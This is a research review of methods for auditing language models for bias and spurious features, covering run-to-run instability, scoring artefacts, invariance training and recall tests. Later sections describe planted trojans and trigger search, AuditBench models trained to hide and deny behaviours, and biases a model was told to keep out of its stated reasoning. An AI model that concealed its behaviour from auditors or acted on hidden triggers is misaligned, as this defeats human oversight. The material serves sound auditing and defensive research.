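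### Repeating the unchanged prompt

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, measured how often decisions change when the prompt stays the same. They ran an AI agent ten times on each of 16 invented patient cases and recorded six yes-or-no decisions per run. Two runs of the same case differed on 8.7% of decisions, a rate they call the *instability floor*. It was 2.2% for moving the patient to intensive care and 17.9% for caution with controlled drugs, which the prompt never defined. Across six models, the average floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%, so one model's floor is a poor guide to another's.

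An audit that reports a flip rate should report this floor beside it. But a flip rate no higher than the floor doesn't prove that the feature is harmless. Let p be the chance of a yes without the feature and q the chance with it. Single answers to the two versions differ with probability

p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = ½[2p(1 − p) + 2q(1 − q)] + (p − q)².

The terms in square brackets are the rates at which repeated answers to the same version disagree, and the feature adds only the square of its effect. If the model says yes 90% of the time to both versions, 18% of pairs flip by chance. If the feature raises the rate from 85% to 95%, 18.5% flip. This ten-point effect adds only half a point to the flip rate, but comparing the two approval rates shows it directly.

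In a small pilot by the same team, rerunning the agent with an identical patient description flipped 5 of 24 decisions. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid, the US health insurance for people on low incomes, flipped 6. Without the rerun, those six flips could have passed for a finding. (The researchers had reworded one prompt in the reference run, so even this comparison is rough.)

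The floor also has to measure the same kind of quantity as the effect. In *AgentFairBench*, Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) describe a mistake in their earlier draft. They had compared the gap between the highest and lowest scores among six demographic groups with the difference between two repeat runs. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, which they read as a substantial disparity. But the gap between the highest and lowest of six random numbers is, on average, about 2.25 times the difference between two, so chance explained nearly all of the gap.

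Turning down the randomness only partly solves the problem. At the lowest setting, three of the four models that Bellibatlu and colleagues ran locally never disagreed with themselves, but a model on a commercial server did so in 2.3% of comparisons. A majority vote over five runs removed 39% of the main model's floor. Both changes also alter the system under test, so an audit should use the settings that users get, repeat both versions of each prompt and check whether the flips favour one direction. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar test for free text, which turns the answers into embeddings and compares their distribution with the one produced by repeated sampling alone.

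Some effects are easy to distinguish from variation between runs. In *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026), rerunning a set of triage dilemmas shifted the models' choices by 1.1 percentage points on average, while the tested influences shifted them by 15.

### Errors made by the scoring program

A model can get different scores for the same answer when it words that answer differently. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested how much this scoring problem contributes to models' reported sensitivity to prompt wording. They gave seven models questions from six benchmarks, using 12 templates that varied the instructions and the answer format but not the question. The models were small open ones, such as Gemma 2 9B, and commercial ones from 2024 and early 2025.

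The researchers scored most of the answers twice. The first scoring used the usual methods. For multiple-choice questions, this meant comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to the options, which can fail to credit a model that would have given the right answer in another form. For open questions, a program extracted the answer and matched it against the correct one. In the second scoring, an AI judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, read the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, then decided whether the reply meant the same as the correct answer.

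With the usual method, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25% to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation to 0.5 points. Model rankings also became steadier. The table shows the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means the models rank in the same order under every template.

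| Benchmark | Models compared | Usual scoring | AI judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 0.30 | 0.92 |
| OpenbookQA | 4 | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| GPQA Diamond | 4 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| MATH | 7 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The judge made no difference on MATH because the benchmark's usual scoring program already recognises equivalent expressions. So the problem is crude matching, which careful rules can avoid as well as a judge can.

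Poor scoring probably explains many of the huge swings in accuracy in the older literature, but not every flip in an individual answer. Hua and colleagues go further and conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of scoring, but their own human check suggests the narrower conclusion. People marked the answers to 50 questions per benchmark under all 12 templates. On 27% of the questions, the model was right under some templates and wrong under others. On GPQA Diamond, that happened on 48%. Average accuracy can stay level while individual answers change, as in the loan example, where equal numbers of flips in opposite directions cancelled out.

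The form of the question can also create or remove a bias. An earlier benchmark on charitable aid found that models favoured minority applicants when rating applications one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking applications side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tried to reproduce this in hiring, lending and medical triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, using applications that differed only in the name. Minority applicants still had an advantage in ratings, but it was about half as large. In hiring, the results ruled out a ranking penalty as large as the original one, but the data on lending and triage were too noisy to tell. The advantage of being listed first was as large as any demographic effect they measured. The models also nearly always recognised a transparent audit as an audit. An auditor can rotate the order of candidates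 and ask the question in the form the real system uses, but it is harder to correct for a model recognising the test.

### Edits that change more than one thing

Names are the most common tool for testing racial bias, but they can also suggest class, nationality or age. When Morla and colleagues checked what a model inferred from the names in their benchmark, it identified the intended race almost perfectly, but the social status it inferred also closely followed race. So when a model answers differently for two sets of names, it is responding to everything the names suggest, not race alone. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from earlier name studies.

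Some of the side effects come from how models split text into tokens, not from anything about people. Models split unfamiliar names into several tokens. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (2026), a study of search models, used 60 names, and the ones that were split were mostly in the Asian, Black and Hispanic groups. A search model that handled split words badly could look racially biased for that reason alone. People with those names would still be worse off, but the fix would be different.

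Testing several names per group helps separate a group effect from the effect of one particular name, and testing several kinds of cue shows how widely a finding holds. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) signalled race and gender through first names, dialect, earlier conversations and explicit labels, and reached inconsistent conclusions about the same group. The models may really treat a dialect differently from a label, so careful researchers name the cue they tested and don't generalise to the group.

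Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, combined several of these controls. They used two names per group as well as explicit labels, and compared patients on the same case with the same random seed (the number that starts the sampling). An older test, Q-Pain, had found differences in treatment between groups with GPT-2 and GPT-3. Across 24 configurations of 17 newer models, none of 1,386 comparisons remained significant after correction. Pain ratings were very close between groups, but the first of their two studies could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions. Results varied far more between configurations than between patients. The same reference patient got the high opioid dose in 6% to 93% of responses, depending on the configuration.

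### Comparing an edit with a paraphrase

Changing only the gender words in a prompt still changes its text, and models react to changes in text. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each edit with a harmless paraphrase of about the same size. On 919 medical exam questions where gender was irrelevant, swapping the patient's gender flipped 14.9% of an 8-billion-parameter model's answers, while paraphrasing one sentence flipped 14.1%. The difference was not significant. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the rates were 7.4% and 6.0%, a small but significant difference.

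The size of the paraphrase matters because almost any small edit would look harmless compared with a heavy paraphrase. On one triage question, rewording 5% of the tokens flipped 6% of answers, and rewording 60% flipped 14%.

Rerunning the same prompt is too weak a control on its own. Yang and colleagues revisited an earlier study that had found models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. They tested 24 combinations of four kinds of edit, three questions and two models. Fourteen changed the answers more than reruns did, but 12 of those changed them no more than a matched paraphrase did. Of 120 statistical tests against the paraphrases, five were significant, all for colourful language on the smaller model.

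This control can also be too strict. A paraphrase of a patient's story may shift the emphasis or make the patient sound less reliable, so some of the flips it causes are reasonable. The edit under test must then cause even more flips to count as an influence. With only 100 patient descriptions, the reanalysis could easily have missed modest effects.

Comparing only how much answers change can also hide a bias. Suppose a paraphrase flips 14% of answers, half in each direction, and a gender swap flips 14%, all against women. The flip rates are equal, but only the swap disadvantages anyone. Yang and colleagues address this with a regression that measures the direction of change. They asked two Qwen3 models whether short biographies described a professor or a nurse. Changing the person to a woman lowered the log odds of "professor" by about 0.5, enough to reduce a 50% chance to 38%. This added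 less than one percentage point to the flip rate because the models gave most answers a very high probability.

A signed test over many inputs, like the one Arcuschin and colleagues used on loan applications, cancels out random reactions to wording. It doesn't cancel out a side effect that the edits share, such as the real qualifications that some edits added when they made the applicant a Spanish speaker. To remove that effect, one needs a second edit with the same side effect but without the feature.

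### The case for treating people differently

An influence that passes all of these tests is a flaw only if the feature should not matter. The US military draft applies only to men, so a question about it should get different answers for men and women. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, argue that most of the field has forgotten such cases. They reviewed 37 fairness benchmarks for language models and classed 32 as rewarding a model that ignores groups altogether.

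Their own benchmarks contain 16,000 questions in eight sets. Half of the questions require the model to distinguish between groups, and half require it to treat them equally. One question asks which item a clothing shop that bans headwear may refuse to allow at a job interview, a baseball cap or a hijab. The answer is the cap, because US law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice. Four sets are *descriptive*, meaning the answers depend on facts or law. The other four are *normative*, meaning they depend on a stated value, such as whether a stereotyped assumption does more harm than another false assumption.

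They score each model in two ways. Let A be the number of questions calling for a distinction on which the model picks the right group, N the number of such questions, and W the number of equal-treatment questions on which it singles out a group anyway. Then

difference awareness = A / N,

contextual awareness = A / (A + W).

If a model gets 600 of 1,000 required distinctions right and wrongly singles out a group 200 times, it scores 0.60 on difference awareness and 0.75 on the share of its distinctions that are correct (600 of 800). A model that never distinguishes between groups scores 0 on difference awareness, even if it looks fair on other measures.

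Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o scored at least 0.95 on two popular fairness tests but seldom above 0.75 on the new measures. More capable models had better contextual awareness, but not better difference awareness. Telling models to be unbiased made difference awareness worse in nearly every case. With that instruction, some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation answered that neither sex was. The ten models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are out of date, but an instruction to be unbiased could conflict with a factual question in any model.

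### The case for strict invariance

A rule that a person's group must never affect the answer is easy to test, because testers can swap the group and see whether the answer changes, without having to decide what is relevant. The rule is also close to US federal law on hiring and lending, which generally prohibits decisions based on race, sex or religion, with limited exceptions.

Another, more practical argument is that a model allowed to consider a person's group may do so where it shouldn't. Demir and colleagues warn of answers that assume a person is less capable or repeat stereotypes. In one of their examples, a model described a male change-management executive's job as guiding staff through reorganisations, but a female executive's job as largely about gender inclusion. Wang and colleagues accept that treating groups differently in the wrong situation is unfair discrimination, and one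 of their experiments supports this concern. Prompts that encouraged models to notice differences improved difference awareness but lowered contextual awareness, so the models also found more differences where there were none.

The disagreement is therefore mostly about whether anyone can reliably tell legitimate influences from wrong ones. Strict invariance is a good default for a yes-or-no loan decision, but applied to everything a chatbot writes, it would require false answers about the military draft. Normative questions are harder, and some of Wang and colleagues' answers are disputable. One set treats it as correct that an underrepresented group should get extra recruitment efforts, which many people would reject.

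### Labelling what is relevant

Demir and colleagues tried to judge, one prompt at a time, whether an influence is wrong. They built 2,582 counterfactual pairs from public collections of user requests, health questions and facts about well-known people. The prompts in each pair differ only in race (black or white) or gender (female or male). One language model wrote the pairs, and another labelled them under a policy the team developed with domain experts.

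| Label | Pairs | What the answers should do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invariant | 1,737 | Give the same substance and tone | Cooking instructions |
| Dependent | 379 | Use the information | Notable female or male filmmakers |
| Agnostic | 466 | Either is acceptable | Advice before a blind date |

They used the invariant pairs to study *reinforcement learning*, which trains a model against a reward model and had made answers more helpful overall but widened the gaps between groups. Three AI judges scored whether answers gave the same advice, assumed the same ability, kept a neutral tone and avoided unprompted remarks about race or gender. Standard training lowered all four scores. Each judge saw only one answer and had to imagine the other version, and the judges agreed only modestly, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single score.

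The reward model's preference for white and male prompts explains only part of this. It scored identical answers about 0.24 points higher under those prompts, but the training method (GRPO) compares each answer only with other answers to the same prompt, so a constant bonus cancels out. The reward model also gave answers a smaller bonus under the prompt that had produced them, about 0.09 points for race and 0.15 for gender, and this bonus does not cancel out. The reward model seems to score answers higher when they are tailored to the person's group, and training reinforces the tailoring.

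### Four ways to train for invariance

Call the two prompts x and x′, their answers y and y′, and the reward r. The team tested four changes to the training, all of which connect the two halves of a pair:

- *Response matching* penalises differences between the model's next-word probabilities under x and x′. Free answers started alike and then drifted apart. The female executive's job description came from this method.
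- *Reward symmetrisation* scores each answer under both prompts, after a program has swapped words such as "she" and "he", and averages the two scores. An answer with scores of 10 and 2 still beats one with 5 and 5, so the average doesn't punish a gap. The trained model added whole paragraphs of commentary about demographics.
- *Reward expectation matching* pushes the average scores of the two sets of answers together. But a reward model has no common scale across prompts, so equal averages need not mean equally good answers.
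- *Transformed reward expectation matching* solves the scale problem by comparing both sets under the same prompt. With τ for the word swap and E for an average over answers, it minimises

½(E[r(x, y)] − E[r(x, τ(y′))])² + ½(E[r(x′, y′)] − E[r(x′, τ(y))])².

Advice written for a man should score as well as advice written for a woman once both address the same person. This last method got the highest scores from the judges, with little loss of general helpfulness. Its remaining failures were mostly unprompted remarks and disclaimers.

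A model trained only on invariant pairs might learn to ignore race and gender everywhere. To test this, the researchers trained on a mixture that also included dependent pairs and prompts without demographic information. They applied the second or the fourth method only to the invariant pairs. The judges' scores on dependent pairs fell under standard training but stayed near their starting level with either method. Models trained with either method still used race and gender where the request called for it, about as much as after standard training.

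Other results from the mixed training are less encouraging. The models kept adapting in free text, but on DiscrimEval, a test of yes-or-no decisions about people, the gap between groups ended as large as under standard training. The fourth method also gave fewer correct answers than standard training on multiple-choice questions from Wang and colleagues' benchmarks that require recognizing a legitimate difference.

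All of these scores depend on the labels. Demir and colleagues call the labels contestable and plan to release the pairs without the scoring rubrics, so as not to present the labels as the truth. Their policy allows a model to give a man and a woman different advice before a blind date. Someone with a stricter view would label that pair invariant, and the same two answers would then count as bias.

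## How well do the methods recover biases that are already known?

A search that reports ten biases may have found nearly all of a model's biases or only a small fraction of them, so researchers test search methods on models whose biases they already know. Some tests use biases that earlier studies documented, and others use a *planted bias*, which researchers put into the model themselves. The methods do well on familiar social biases and on biases written into a model's instructions. They do much worse on behaviours trained into a model, and they almost never recover an exact trigger phrase. Few of the tests measure false positives.

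### Why recall needs precision beside it

Two scores describe a search:

recall = known biases found / all known biases,

precision = real biases reported / all biases reported.

Judging a method takes both recall and precision, because reporting every possible feature would give perfect recall but be useless, and reporting only the most certain finding would probably give perfect precision but miss nearly all the known biases.

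Precision is hard to measure in a rediscovery test. Suppose earlier studies have documented 20 biases in a model, and a program reports 40 features, including 10 of the 20. The program's recall is 50%, but its precision could be anywhere from 25% to 100%, because the other 30 may be errors or real biases that nobody had documented. Planting a bias in the model doesn't solve this, because the model also has biases that researchers didn't plant. To count false positives, researchers need features they know have no effect.

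### Gender and race in hiring

The main rediscovery test uses a hand-designed study, *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). Karvonen and Marks paired professional résumés with job descriptions and tested whether race and gender affected models' hiring decisions. They found effects of 6 to 12 percentage points, even when the models had to infer the applicant's group from indirect cues, and traced these effects to the models' internal representations of race and gender.

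Arcuschin and colleagues ran their automated search on the same résumés without naming race or gender as candidates. The search found each bias in five of seven models, with effects of about 3 to 5 points. For the other two models in each case, it had dropped at least one version of the feature because the model cited it in its stated reasoning. A documented bias can therefore count as a miss if it appears in that reasoning.

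The effects may be smaller because all the models in the automated study reasoned step by step, and Karvonen and Marks had found that models show less bias when they do. The program also wrote its own edits, which may signal race and gender more weakly than the handmade ones. Running the same edits with and without reasoning would separate the two explanations.

Recovering known biases is an easy test of the step that proposes features. Gender and race are among the first things anyone would suggest might sway a biased recruiter, and the proposing model was probably trained on many studies of both. Finding them shows that the edits and the statistics work, but provides little evidence about recall for features that nobody has written about.

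### Four earlier studies and five reruns

Arcuschin and colleagues also took the biases from four older studies and tested them in decision tasks.

| Subject of the earlier study | Result of the automated test |
|---|---|
| Gender, racial and cultural bias in three languages | On GPT-3.5-turbo, six significant effects in English, one in Arabic and none in Russian |
| Anti-Muslim bias, signalled by names or by stated religion | Seven significant effects, five of them unstated |
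| Political bias when a model plays a Democrat or a Republican | Playing a Republican shifted the answers 1.6 to 3 times as much |
| Demographic bias in debates and career advice | On Gemma 2 9B, no significant effects |

The researchers supplied the features here, so these results test only whether the program can measure a bias, not whether it can propose one. The last result conflicts with the original study. Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that the bias may appear in debates and career advice but not in yes-or-no decisions. The program could also have missed a small effect. Repeating the original tasks on Gemma 2 9B would show whether that model has the bias at all.

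The search was run five times on loan decisions by Gemma 3 12B, with a different random seed each time, to test whether its results were stable. It found a gender bias in all five runs and an effect of English proficiency in four. Any bias found in more than one run had the same direction each time.

One run can therefore miss a bias that another finds. If a bias turns up in 80% of runs, at least one of two independent runs will find it 96% of the time. But the 5% limit on false findings applies to each run separately, so the chance of at least one false finding grows to as much as 23% over five independent runs.

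### Known shortcuts in text classifiers

Ravuru and Srivastava, who write candidate features as code, chose BERT and RoBERTa as targets because earlier work had established which shortcuts each uses. Classifiers that decide whether one sentence follows from another have two well-known shortcuts. They tend to answer "follows" when the sentences share many words, and "contradicts" when the second sentence contains a negation.

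The program found both. Its final ten features included three versions of word overlap, a rule for negation and one for the length of the second sentence. Edits to the text confirmed that BERT relied on nine of the ten and RoBERTa on six. These figures give the share of the program's own list that each classifier used, not recall. The three features that only BERT used all concerned contradictions, and their effect on RoBERTa was below 3 points in each of three training runs. That looks more like a real difference between the classifiers than a failure of the test.

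A dataset of online comments labelled for toxicity gives a better measure of recall. The comments are also marked for mentions of eight groups, such as religious groups, and classifiers often treat the mere mention of a group as a sign of toxicity. Without access to those marks, the program found patterns covering six of the eight groups and missed only "male" and "female". For comparison, the researchers listed the ten single words most strongly associated with a label. All ten were insults, so this simpler method found none of the groups.

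Ravuru and Srivastava also checked for false positives, using the film reviews in which removing words such as "excellent" had hardly changed BERT's predictions. The program correctly rejected all 13 such patterns they tested. This is one of the few direct checks for false positives on any of these methods, but it covers only one classifier and one training run.

### Biases planted in the instructions

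The quickest way to plant a bias is to instruct the model to have it. Arcuschin and colleagues used system prompts to tell Gemma 3 27B to favour or disfavour applicants with a certain feature. In half of the prompts, they told it to keep the bias out of its reasoning, and in the other half to state it openly. With 20 features, two directions and these two kinds of instruction, there were 80 cases.

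The program reported 34 of the 40 secret biases it should have reported, each with the right direction, and correctly left out all 40 open ones. Its recall for secret biases is therefore 34 / 40 = 85%. With only 40 cases, the 95% interval for recall is wide, from about 71% to 93%. The result is usually given as an accuracy of (34 + 40) / 80 = 92.5%, which also counts the open biases it left out.

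All six misses came from the check on the model's reasoning, which wrongly counted ordinary financial arguments as mentions of the feature. This suggests a better check would raise recall more than a larger sample, at least for biases this strong. An explicit order to favour a group probably shifts decisions by far more than the 3 or 4 points typical of the biases the program found in ordinary models, so this test provides little evidence about recall for small effects.

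The test also can't produce a false positive in the usual sense, because all 80 cases contained a real bias. Adding system prompts with an irrelevant instruction, such as one about answer format, would have shown how often the program reports a bias that isn't there.

### Biases planted in a reward model

Wang and colleagues tested the recall of their method for finding flaws in reward models. The method searches for attributes that the reward model favors but a stronger judge disfavors. For the test, they used copies of one reward model in both roles and altered the scores. If an answer had the planted attribute, they added b points to one copy's score and subtracted b from the other's. They also added random noise to both scores to represent everything else that affects them. The three planted attributes were an opening such as "Sure" or "Certainly", section headings, and bulleted or numbered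 lists.

They then checked whether the language model that reads answers and scores would propose the right attribute. For the "Sure" opening, it often did so even when noise almost hid the planted effect. This suggests that the model was not relying much on the scores, because an enthusiastic opening is an obvious thing to mention when someone asks what distinguishes one chatbot answer from another.

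How often the attribute appeared in the sampled answers mattered more. The model proposed it most reliably when many of the answers had it and many did not, and did poorly when almost none or almost all did. This fits the discovery of the triple spaces, which depended on a typing error in one sampled answer. Wang and colleagues conclude that their search probably hasn't missed any obvious and widespread bias. Even that conclusion has limited support, because each setting had only ten trials, and ten successes out of ten would still be compatible with a true rate of about 72%.

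### Trigger phrases in the 2023 competition

The hardest recovery test so far required contestants to find the exact words of a planted trigger. A *trojan*, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a certain trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes the Trojan Detection Challenge of 2023, whose organisers trained 1,000 trojans into small language models from the Pythia family. There were 100 target texts, each with ten triggers that made the model write it. Contestants had full access to the model's parameters. They were given all the target texts and the triggers for 20 of them, and had to work out the triggers for the other 80.

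The organisers used two scores. Let Y be the planted triggers for a target text and X the contestant's guesses. Then

recall = the average over y in Y of the highest BLEU(x, y) among all x in X,

trigger success = the average BLEU between the model's output and the target text.

*BLEU* measures how many short word sequences two texts share, from 0 for none to 1 for identical texts. A recall of 0.16 therefore means that the closest guesses shared a few words with the real triggers, not that someone found 16% of them.

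| Method | Recall | Trigger success |
|---|---|---|
| Universal adversarial triggers | 0.131 | 0.030 |
| ARCA | 0.077 | 0.358 |
| GCG, standard version | 0.109 | 0.068 |
| GCG, winning team's version | 0.167 | 0.987 |
| Random sentences similar to the known triggers | 0.14–0.17 | – |

The first method is the gradient search of Wallace and colleagues. GCG is a later version that considers replacements at every position before each change. The winning team's strings made the model produce the target text almost every time, but they were no better as guesses at the planted triggers than random sentences, which share some words with the triggers by chance. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models*, a later thesis by Maloyan (2026), puts the random-sentence baseline at about 0.14, which would leave the winners slightly ahead but still far from recovering the triggers.

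The search maximises the probability of the target text, which many strings other than the planted trigger can make high. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ strings of ten tokens. Even if only one in 10³⁰ produced the target text, 10¹⁷ strings would work, and nothing in the search favours the planted one. Contestants found that small changes to many planted triggers made the target text even more likely. They also tried optimising several other quantities, but none singled out the planted triggers.

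Every method that searches for a string by its effect has the same problem. Any working string is enough for an attacker, but an auditor still needs follow-up edits like CHIVE's.

The competition also gave a reason for caution about planted behaviours. One team found that searching for a trigger went much faster if the search started from the trigger for an unrelated target text. Planting the triggers had apparently given them something in common inside the model. That shortcut would not exist for a sensitivity acquired in ordinary training.

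### What a longer programme found

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, ran a larger effort called TrojAI, which began in 2020. Its main goal was to detect whether a given model contained a trojan, and it later also covered how to remove one. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), compares two main approaches. *Weight analysis* looks for statistical oddities in a model's parameters. It is fast but gets much worse on large models. *Trigger inversion* works backwards from the behaviour to an input that causes it, as in the 2023 competition. The report calls trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach, especially on the larger models of the later rounds.

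This doesn't contradict the competition's result. Finding a short string with a suspiciously strong effect may be enough to decide that a model has a trojan, even if the string isn't the planted one. But Reese and colleagues also found such strings in ordinary models. They call these "natural" trojans and trace them to shortcuts that models learn from their training data, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. A natural trojan is a false positive for someone looking for sabotage, but a correct find for someone looking for spurious features.

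They consider the problem unsolved for large language models. There are too many possible inputs, and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the course of a conversation instead of a fixed phrase.

A newer approach searches for the behaviour rather than the trigger. It has a model continue thousands of short, random snippets of text, then ranks the continuations by how much more likely they are under that model than under another. If the model has a backdoor, its hidden output often appears near the top, even when nobody supplies the trigger. An auditor can learn from this what the model may do, but not which feature of the prompt causes it.

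### Hidden behaviours in AuditBench

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an AI agent can find and describe a behaviour planted in a model. The researchers trained 14 such behaviours into versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from 2024. Some, such as flattery, appear in most answers, while others depend on a feature of the prompt. For example, one version gives only positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic, and another is sceptical of AI regulation when the user brings up specific laws.

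The team planted each behaviour in two ways, by training on conversations that show it or on invented documents that describe it. The models often disclosed the behaviour when asked, so the team also trained them not to, using two methods. The four combinations for each of the 14 behaviours give 56 models.

The investigator is an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions a model at length and then makes ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and the run counts as a success if any of the ten is right. The agent ran 16 times on every model with every set of tools. Besides ordinary chat, it could have one of these additions:

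| Addition to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Raw text for the model to continue, written by a helper model | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Opening words for the model's answer, chosen by a helper model | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

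The helper models mattered because the agent used the tools badly on its own. In two-thirds of the runs that offered text completion without a helper, the agent never used it. Some tools made results worse by distracting the agent. When it had Petri's transcripts, it questioned the model only about a third as often and instead followed up behaviours that Petri had flagged, many of which were irrelevant. It recognised excessive deference to users more often (in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17) but concern for animal welfare less often (in 37 of 64, down from 60). Petri had used its standard scenarios, which are mostly about high-stakes sabotage and were not meant to cover such behaviours.

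The preference for Anthropic's staff is the closest match to a spurious feature. The agent rarely found it through chat, and none of the tools that read or change the model's activations helped. On models with the weaker training against confession, the agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when a helper had the model write the user's messages. The model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent then compared the feedback the model gave users from different companies.

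The success rates measure only recall. Each model has one planted behaviour, so a successful run can include nine wrong guesses. Some of those may describe real quirks of Llama, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove. All 56 models have a planted behaviour. Running the agent on an unmodified model would show how often it reports a hidden behaviour when none was planted. The agent is also a small model by current standards, and a stronger one may make better use of the same tools.

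### Are planted behaviours a fair test?

The usual objection is that deliberately training a behaviour into a model makes it unnaturally easy to find, and AuditBench gives some support for this. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest type of model, which was trained on documents and with the weaker method for discouraging confession. The success rate fell to 22.2% on the hardest type, which was trained on conversations and with the stronger method. Text completion with a helper reached over 80% on models trained on documents, probably because continuing a document closely resembles their training. On the hardest type, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about two points.

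Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, examined the objection more carefully. (A *model organism* is a model with a planted behaviour.) They planted three harmless quirks in two small models of about a billion parameters: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines when the subject is military. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Any remaining difference in how easily a tool finds the quirk should come mostly from how it was planted.

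Four tools that read or change activations did much better on some versions than on others, and the ranking of the training methods differed across quirks and between the two models. Mixing in unrelated training data had no consistent effect, although many people expected it to hide a quirk. In eight comparisons, it made the quirk harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two, and made little difference in four.

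The quirks were usually harder to find when they were worked into the data of the model's original training instead of added in a separate round at the end. They were also usually harder to find when a fresh model was trained on the answers of a model that already had the quirk. Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in the models that had learned it from another. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that specially written training data has an unnatural style that leaves a trace, and that a model learning from another model's ordinary answers doesn't pick up that trace.

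According to *your model organisms might be fried*, planting a behaviour may also damage a model in unrelated ways and make it less coherent, so that it no longer resembles a system anyone would use. Many models also show the planted behaviour in response to unrelated text. Ranking random continuations exploits this and raised the agent's average success on AuditBench to 73%, higher than any tool in the original study. *How to train your model organism* (2026) reports that measures of a planted model's realism correlate with audit results, although this doesn't show that realism causes the difference.

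The objection is strongest for tools that examine a model's internals. These tools did well on planted biases but added nothing when Karvonen and colleagues tried them on natural behaviour, which fits the objection. It is weaker for counterfactual pairs. Adding or removing a feature measures only how the answers change, so two models that react equally strongly should give similar results however they acquired the reaction. The objection still applies to choosing which feature to test, because planting a bias can leave traces that reveal the feature.

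Planted behaviours can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained to deny what they do, while a model that favours formal writing has no such training. The scores are therefore not a reliable upper limit on what the methods would achieve in practice. A more informative test would plant the same feature at several strengths, from about 2 points to 20, report recall for each, and include models with nothing planted.

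The table gives the available figures, with a dash where the researchers did not measure one. It includes the test by Bastings and colleagues of whether attribution finds planted words. They counted only as many top-ranked words as the shortcut contained, so each planted word missing from that list means one false positive in it.

| Method | Test | Recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed features and edited pairs (Arcuschin and colleagues) | Gender and race in hiring | Both found, each in 5 of 7 models | – |
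| Proposed features and edited pairs (Arcuschin and colleagues) | 40 secret biases in system prompts | 85% | – |
| Features written as code (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Groups mentioned in toxic comments | 6 of 8 | – |
| Features written as code (Ravuru and Srivastava) | Opinion words in film reviews | – | 0 of 13 |
| Reward-model search, proposals only (Wang and colleagues) | Three planted attributes | Highest for attributes in a middling share of answers | – |
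| Search by optimisation (Maloyan and colleagues) | Planted trigger phrases | About the same as random sentences | – |
| Agent with chat only (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 56 models with planted behaviours | 35.5% | – |
| Agent with text completion and a helper (Sheshadri and colleagues) | 56 models with planted behaviours | 58.0% | – |
| Attribution by gradient length (Bastings and colleagues) | Planted words, BERT | 87–100% | 0–13% of top-ranked words |
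| CHIVE (Karvonen and colleagues) | Another agent redoes the edits | – | About 10% of claims failed |

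## How should findings be ranked by their importance for safety?

A search for spurious features can return dozens of confirmed findings, and a developer rarely has time to fix them all. The search methods filter or rank their candidates, but none of these methods measures harm.

| Method | What keeps a candidate on the list |
|---|---|
| Proposed features and edited pairs (Arcuschin and colleagues) | More flips in one direction than chance would produce, and reasoning that rarely cites the feature |
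| Reward-model search (Wang and colleagues) | A higher reward with the attribute, although a judge prefers the answer without it |
| BiasScope (Lai and colleagues) | A higher error rate for the AI judge |
| CHIVE (Karvonen and colleagues) | A surprising behaviour in at least 30% of responses, with a cause that an edit can change |

Statistical significance is an especially poor guide to harm, because with enough data even a trivial effect becomes significant. Reward gain is only slightly better. In the reward-model search, triple spaces between words raised the reward about as much as unsourced quotations did, and the judge rated the spaces worse. Yet extra spaces can't mislead a reader the way invented evidence can. BiasScope counts an AI judge's errors, which are at least real mistakes, but it gives a wrong verdict on a logic puzzle the same weight as one on faulty code.

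### From effect size to harm

A rough estimate of the harm that a feature causes is

harm = N × f × Δ × h,

where N is the number of decisions the model makes, f is the share of prompts that contain the feature, Δ is the effect size as a fraction, and h is the average harm of one changed decision. Discovery methods normally measure only Δ. Most of the other criteria for ranking findings concern N, f or h.

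The stakes of the decision determine h. A wrongly refused refund is easier to put right than a wrongful prison sentence.

Most experiments add the feature to every test prompt, so they give no information about f. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) argue in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that safety evaluations should connect the severity of a behaviour with its probability. Red teaming can't do this because it deliberately seeks out prompts that cause failures.

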